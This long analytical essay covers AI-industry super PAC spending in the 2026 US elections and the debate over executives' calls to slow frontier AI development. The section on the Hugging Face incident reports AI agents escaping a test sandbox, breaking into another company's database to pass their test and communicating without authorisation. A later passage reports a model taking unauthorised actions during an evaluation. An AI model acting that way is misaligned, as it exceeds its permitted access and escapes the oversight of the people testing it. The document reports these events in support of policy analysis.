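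The attacks raised Bores's profile. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought he was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that being targeted helped him. Safety advocates rallied to him. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, argued that the industry meant to destroy one safety-minded politician as a warning to the others. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher by about 5,000 votes. He came second of five candidates, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

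Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, credited the backlash, telling Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He is probably right about the first few months, since Weigel noticed the boost well before Public First's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race in February. But Bores's supporters went on to spend more than $19 million, which would have made almost any state legislator better known. Nobody can say how much of his 35% came from anger at the attacks and how much from advertising for him.

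Leading the Future got very little for its money. Lasher, also a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Before the vote, Carson had said of the two men, "We win either way." On election night, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future did not celebrate publicly. An article reposted by Encode AI quoted a person familiar with the group's strategy as saying that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

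### What the Manhattan race cost

Published totals for AI money in the race range from $21 million to nearly $30 million, mostly because the reports counted different groups.

| Money from AI-linked groups | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Public First's super PACs, for Bores | $13.2 million |
| The two networks together | $21.3 million |
| All groups supporting Bores | $19.3 million |
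| All groups on both sides | $27.4 million |

Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks. The $27.4 million in federal filings also includes about $6 million from other supporters of Bores, including the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Reports published before the primary give lower figures because spending was still under way. Later reports attribute $15 million to Public First, perhaps because they include money it passed to allied committees.

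These totals exclude the $10 million that, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Lasher. With that money added, outside groups spent about $18 million to stop Bores or elect Lasher, and about $19 million to elect Bores. AI-linked groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money had "buried" him.

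### Whether Public First serves Anthropic

Leading the Future said Bores was the candidate a company had bought. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, accused Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" of spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, who was running against Bores, told him he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Carson called the conflict a fight between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters.

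Public First had raised $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic's $20 million was a quarter of the total. Carson said he had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave anything, and that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated too. Outsiders can't check this, because Public First Action does not publish the names of its donors.

Anthropic barred the group from using its gift on elections, but this restriction achieves less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million for public education and $60 million in unrestricted money can spend all $60 million on elections and use Anthropic's gift for the education. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, posted early in the campaign, pointed out that nobody had disclosed where the money in Public First's super PACs really came from. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million, and Larsen is an investor in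 Anthropic.

The secrecy is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that Public First wants laws favouring Anthropic over its competitors, since Anthropic has to comply with the RAISE Act and SB 53. Leading the Future is open to the same suspicion, since its donors own shares in companies that would have to follow stricter rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised The Intercept's finding that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

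### Why the advertisements avoided AI

Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and that its closest reference to AI was praise for technology investment that would help "defeat China". Both networks typically ran ads about subjects other than AI. Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026) described ads about immigration and health care from groups whose real interest was AI.

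Leading the Future and Public First both talked mostly about issues other than AI because AI had low salience, meaning that voters cared more about other issues. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 voters about 39 issues. According to Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th. Leading the Future also had another reason to avoid the subject, because most voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and were unlikely to support a candidate who promised to be lenient with the industry. But that doesn't explain Public First, which had majority opinion on its side, so low salience was probably the bigger reason.

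In one exception, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an ad in Kansas that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican senator it supported, Roger Marshall, lost, which did not encourage other groups to run similar ads.

### Win rates and contested races

Two days after the election, Bloomberg counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate seat in Mississippi, so its final win rate could be between 85% and 90%, compared with 59% for Public First.

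These rates reflect the networks' choice of races more than the effect of their money. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A committee that backed 74 certain winners and chose sides in 18 close races by coin toss could expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90%, even if its spending changed no votes.

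Leading the Future used much the same approach. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the rest went to primaries, where a few hundred thousand dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar to voters, or to safe seats, where the money earns the winner's gratitude. The table lists seven contested races in which one or both networks had backed a candidate, often only in the primary.

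| Race | Candidate | Network and approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and an allied super PAC, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $300,000 | Won |
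| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $860,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $263,000 | Won |

Both Democrats won and five of the six Republicans lost, regardless of which network had supported them. If voters had been choosing based on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. The list is short and leaves out races that nobody thought were close, but party explains these results much better than AI money does.

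The industry's most embarrassing defeat was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Public First's best evidence that its spending mattered comes from primaries. It spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in the March primary and won easily in November. That much money could have decided such a close primary. Public First also supported Scott Wiener, who won his race for Congress two years after Newsom vetoed his bill, SB 1047.

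Guardrails Alliance did well on election night for a five-month-old group. It opposed Buckhout and Flint, who both lost, but so did many other Republicans. Its campaign against Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles is better evidence of influence. Gomez, a sitting Democrat endorsed by Leading the Future, lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, on whom Guardrails Alliance had spent $300,000, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A national swing between the parties can't explain that result. Still, Gonzales-Torres ran to the left of Gomez on many issues besides AI.

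### Data centres and the swing to the Democrats

Democrats won both houses of Congress, along with governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the new governors had all taken a hard line on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures restricting data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio.

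In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76% said they would oppose it. Two-thirds said AI would harm society more than it would help. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* adds the first two figures together and reports that 56% of voters named "AI and data centers" as crucial or major. But Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centres alone, and voters can object to the noise of a nearby data centre without having any view on frontier AI.

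Asking whether something was a "major factor" also doesn't make voters choose between issues, so the same voter can call data centres, petrol prices and corruption all major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise found that data centres mattered to more than half of voters but were not the most important issue. Most Republicans in its poll opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still voted Republican.

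Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Of the respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Opponents of data centres were more likely to prefer Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue helped the Democrats, though some people may have taken their view of data centres from the candidate they already liked.

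Neither network caused this. Public First had campaigned for safety reports and state laws, not against data centres. In Ohio and Texas, where data centres featured most heavily, the big outside spenders were the cryptocurrency industry and Elon Musk.

### Whether the money frightened legislators

Super PACs can influence politicians without changing any votes. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White told NPR before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect national AI law, and that the networks were really sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, agreed and took the message to be that anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry would become a target. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*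 quotes a prediction that, as a result, "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing."

The AI super PACs probably did keep some legislators quiet, though this is hard to measure because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. But the politicians whose behaviour is on record were not very frightened. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. In Utah, Doug Fiefia refused to drop his transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign and won his state senate primary that June.

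Leading the Future could not rely even on the candidates it supported. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI "could also destroy our kids". By mid-October, Conway had said he would stop donating, and Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

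The threat was most believable before the Manhattan primary. Afterwards, politicians knew that an attack might bring them millions of dollars from the other side, and that the attacker did not want to repeat the experience. Even before the votes came in, Piper (2026) had concluded in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry's methods don't work for AI. Most voters have no opinion on how to regulate cryptocurrency, so a politician loses little by giving in to that industry, but giving in to AI companies had become unpopular. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the AI industry's money.

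### The claim of a mandate

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wanted the new Democratic majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas for technology executives. Bores had said after his defeat that his race showed AI was no longer a minor issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

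Voters can give a mandate for a policy only if they know a candidate supports it and choose the candidate partly for that reason. Few could have learned about safety testing or incident reports from ads about immigration. Those who voted on data centres were mostly thinking about water, noise and electricity bills. Rutinel, Public First's favourite example, ran on his record of regulating AI in Colorado, but the state's best-known AI law was against algorithmic discrimination, a cause of the AI ethics scholars.

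After his victory on election night, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own creation might wipe out humanity. He used the safety advocates' warning as an accusation against rich men, much as critics of Altman and Amodei had done in 2023.

The vote gives politicians good reason to think that toughness towards AI companies is popular, which may benefit safety advocates, but politicians can't learn from it which rules the public wants. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded the winners that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats don't have that many, and a network that wants to stop a law needs far fewer supporters in Congress than one that wants to pass it.

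## The reaction to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

While the super PACs were paying for advertisements about immigration, people at the leading AI companies began to ask publicly for limits on their own work, with more than a thousand employees doing so in July 2026 and the chief executives in September. Since 2023, critics had accused safety advocates of fronting for these companies, which were now asking for some of the things the advocates wanted. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" the year before, repeated the accusation but also made a better argument.

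### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

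The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. They found a flaw in another company's software and used it to reach the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face's database to get secret information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI had told them to pursue "advanced exploitation", so it is unsurprising that they hacked something, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face.

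OpenAI first treated the breach as a security failure. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), also covers unauthorised communication between agents, including a message board that reappeared after being wiped.

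This was the same kind of failure as the boat-racing program that Jack Clark described in 2025, which went in circles because circling scored points. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, described the agents' behaviour as score-seeking and not as part of a longer-term scheme. The incident is therefore good evidence that developers can lose control of capable models during a test, but much weaker evidence that models will hide their goals and try to take power, which is what many safety advocates fear most.

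### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

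The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported the request and described it as preparation for future coordination. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

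### Amodei's September essay

Shortly before Amodei published his own proposal, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who stayed, supported him and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, blamed Coxon for setting off a "mass panic". His resignation made it harder to accuse him of promoting his employer's product, but some people still did. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentioned the possibility that the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign and called the question irrelevant.

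On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

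Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

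Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, he wrote, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the 2023 letter also called for time to set up regulators and audits, and in September 2026 Amodei was still asking for both.

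Sam Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wanted a good deal more than that. An unreleased model can still help build its successor, and the most dangerous model in the Hugging Face incident was one OpenAI had never released.

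### Sacks's answer, "go ahead"

Sacks had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser and helped lead the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 September he posted a reply to Amodei and Altman, which Townhall (2026) printed in full. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, adding that their two companies had a duopoly and, by their own account, a growing lead. He said that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down, and "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

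Unlike most of what Sacks had written about Anthropic, this argument works even if Amodei is sincere. The usual answer is that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, though both would be better off cooperating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the problem in July.

Suppose two companies each have $50 billion in sales, and if only one delays its next model, it loses $20 billion in sales to the other. Suppose also that each delay makes the world safer, which is worth $5 billion to each company, whichever one delays. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the companies.

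| | Its rival delays | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It delays | $60 billion | $35 billion |
| It continues | $75 billion | $50 billion |

Each company earns $15 billion more by continuing than by delaying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and earn $50 billion each, although they could have earned $60 billion each if both had delayed.

The result depends on the $5 billion figure. A company that valued the safety from its own delay at more than $20 billion would delay alone, and anyone who puts the chance of human extinction above 10% ought to value safety very highly. Sacks could fairly ask why such people were still at work. Their best answer is that delaying alone may add hardly any safety. If the danger comes from whichever company is least careful, a careful company that drops out barely changes it. This argument is also Anthropic's reason for existing, and safety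 advocates have never agreed on whether to believe it.

#### What the companies had already delayed

The leading companies had slowed down a little without permission. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face incident. Around the start of September, Anthropic announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

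These pauses count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, since two competing companies paused for a few weeks. But they did so after something had gone wrong, when they had repairs to make anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

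The public could see very little of this slowdown. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that none of the companies supporting Amodei had named a model that his proposal would delay. Anthropic's summer pause had covered only its higher-risk training environments, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in September.

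#### Whether liability is enough

Sacks also argued that a government approval process was unnecessary because the companies had selfish reasons to be careful. He said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models helped with a damaging cyberattack, and that customers do not want models that behave unpredictably. He was right about both incentives, and they probably explain part of the summer's pauses.

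Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than it has. It does nothing about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Amodei replied in November that he wanted regulation in addition to liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which is the protection that a company trying to use regulation to avoid liability would usually request.

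In his post, Sacks also accused the evaluators of not being independent. He wrote that METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had suggested for the job, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Personal ties between safety groups and Anthropic are common enough for the worry to be reasonable. Anthropic let METR see its internal data and interview its employees that autumn. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This did little to make the company look cautious, but it supported Amodei's argument that progress had sped up.

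### The cartel charge and the subscribers' lawsuit

If slowing down alone is too risky for either company, they could agree to slow down together. Sacks told them not to pretend that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". A few lines later he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". The two statements conflict, because two companies that control a market and agree to hold back their best products are doing what cartels do, and a court might not care that they meant well.

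Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver, a position that looks riskier after the lawsuit.

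Four executives who endorse an essay on the same weekend have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and Musk's three words are weak evidence of a contract. At that point no company had named a product it was holding back. The subscribers might have a stronger argument in the organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up to write standards for themselves, which Wimbish and Dayen call "cartelization". Industries often write joint safety standards, and whether one restrains competition depends on what it requires. Companies would still be free to compete under a rule that they must all monitor their agents, but not under a rule that none of them may train a better model before March.

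The lawsuit helps Amodei's argument in one respect, because it suggests that antitrust law is a real obstacle. It was filed five days after Sacks told him to stop pretending that it was one.

### The White House's refusal

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. On 13 September, speaking in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" raising things that would not happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Basu (2026) noted in *Washington's AI paralysis* that it was unclear whom he meant, since the warnings were coming from the heads of America's leading AI companies. The next day Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy" (Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Advocates Say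 Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*). In another post he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry (Townhall, *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction*, 2026), although his officials had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks that summer.

The serious part of Trump's position is his warning, shared by his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Amodei agrees, and puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that. But in his September essay he hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, which is at least as long as the whole lead. That would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it could not get enough advanced chips.

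In an early reaction from Beijing, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto. Sacks thought China was very unlikely to join. The White House did arrange a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited that month. This was more than the two governments had before, but far short of an agreement to slow down.

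JD Vance was more cautious than Trump. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". In Paris in 2025, he had told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for rules. This is good advice if it leads them to read the details of such proposals. The details of a bill Anthropic proposed in October included federal preemption of state AI laws, though the company had publicly opposed preemption. Anthropic said it still opposed preemption unless strict federal rules came with it, and one of its senior policy officials walked back parts of the bill.

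Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, repeated Sacks's argument that the companies could slow down without Congress. He told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, answered that by this logic Congress could never pass laws on medicine or airplanes. Johnson's position is also hard to reconcile with Vance's suggestion that the companies' request for regulation may be a trick, which would be a reason not to let them write the rules.

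On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had therefore accepted part of the "conspiracy" within about two weeks, but only on a voluntary basis.

### Critics on the left

Many people on the left distrusted the executives as much as Sacks did but drew the opposite conclusion. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, conceded that the warnings deserved attention but called the idea that the companies were best placed to write AI policy "horseshit". She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected. Melat Kiros, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Colorado, wanted legislators to act on "existential threats" while guarding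 against corporate influence.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition, had just been profitable for two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. This argument doesn't depend on Amodei having hidden motives, and he could hardly dispute it, because he was asking for outside inspectors himself.

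Wimbish and Dayen went further and suggested that money was the real reason for the slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending enormous sums on new models, and a slowdown across the industry would let them spend less. But a company can save money by training fewer models, without inviting inspectors in or asking Congress for the power to block its products. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". A company that badly needed cash would not normally delay its best chance to raise it. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in this way.

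The older complaint that warnings of extinction are advertising also came back. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Surfshark, told TechRadar that the warnings could be a "marketing move" and that the threat was fictional, while scams made with AI were real. He was right about the scams, but calling the threat fictional has been harder to defend since July, when an AI system escaped from a test and broke into another company.

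Some safety advocates were also dissatisfied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of what Amodei wanted from Congress but called the safety standards that Anthropic offers as an example "woefully inadequate". He also said that Anthropic encourages everyone else to race by trying to stay ahead.

### "Please shut up"

By October, officials in both parties were tired of AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article whose headline ends "please shut up", reported that even politicians who favoured AI wanted the executives to build their products safely and stop talking about catastrophe. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing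 commentary".

The Democrats she quoted were angry because they thought AI executives were too relaxed about the harm, whereas the Republicans thought the executives were frightening people. Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected that executives like Altman were asking the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said. Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, wanted his party to attack the industry over its political money and its data centres. None of the four politicians was quoted as disputing that AI might be dangerous.

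Officials also had a specific grievance against Anthropic. Amodei had attended the gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Whatever the reason for the delay, it reflected badly on Anthropic because the company wanted everyone to report incidents promptly.

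Curi chose quotations that fitted her theme, but other politicians had reacted differently to the same warnings. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, was due to speak at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders. A fair number of people in Washington believed the warnings even though they disliked the men who delivered them.

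### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, the leading AI companies again called for a slowdown. In his second essay, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he still thought it possible to build AI safely. He proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

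Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal the same day. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and those limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand what it was doing. To pass the first limit, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

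OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate but doesn't measure whether a model will break out of its sandbox, and OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company cited the cost of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

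Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that the requirements were fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb, and that they did not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The same fixed-cost argument had come up in the dispute over SB 53, and the answer was much the same. Amodei had outlined a law for frontier AI, so it should not affect a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices. Sacks's worry has some basis, though, because safety advocates have long warned that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards. If legislators acted on that warning, the law would cover many more companies.

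Besides keeping companies liable, Amodei wanted to let states go further than federal law in most areas, which a company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to ask for. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". This position was clearer than the one in Anthropic's October bill.

#### A six-week delay

This time Amodei gave dates for his promise. Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called this "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, if Anthropic had one. The company also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models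 more capable.

TechRadar had asked in September for something measurable, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticized the result. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to start. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the documents it filed in October for its share sale. It had also released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The critic still believed that something had changed, because false statements in such documents carry legal penalties.

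Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not appear to have punished it for slowing down. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed to the rise, since funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day. If investors do reward caution, a company can slow down alone more easily than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, and Sacks has a point. But six weeks is a short delay. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days by itself and wanted a law to make everyone wait at least 60, which roughly indicates how much longer it thought it could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

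### The bills in Congress

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement". The House had moved quickly on data centres, though. In September, before members went home to campaign, it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for their own electricity costs.

Members of Congress had many ideas for regulating frontier AI. Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

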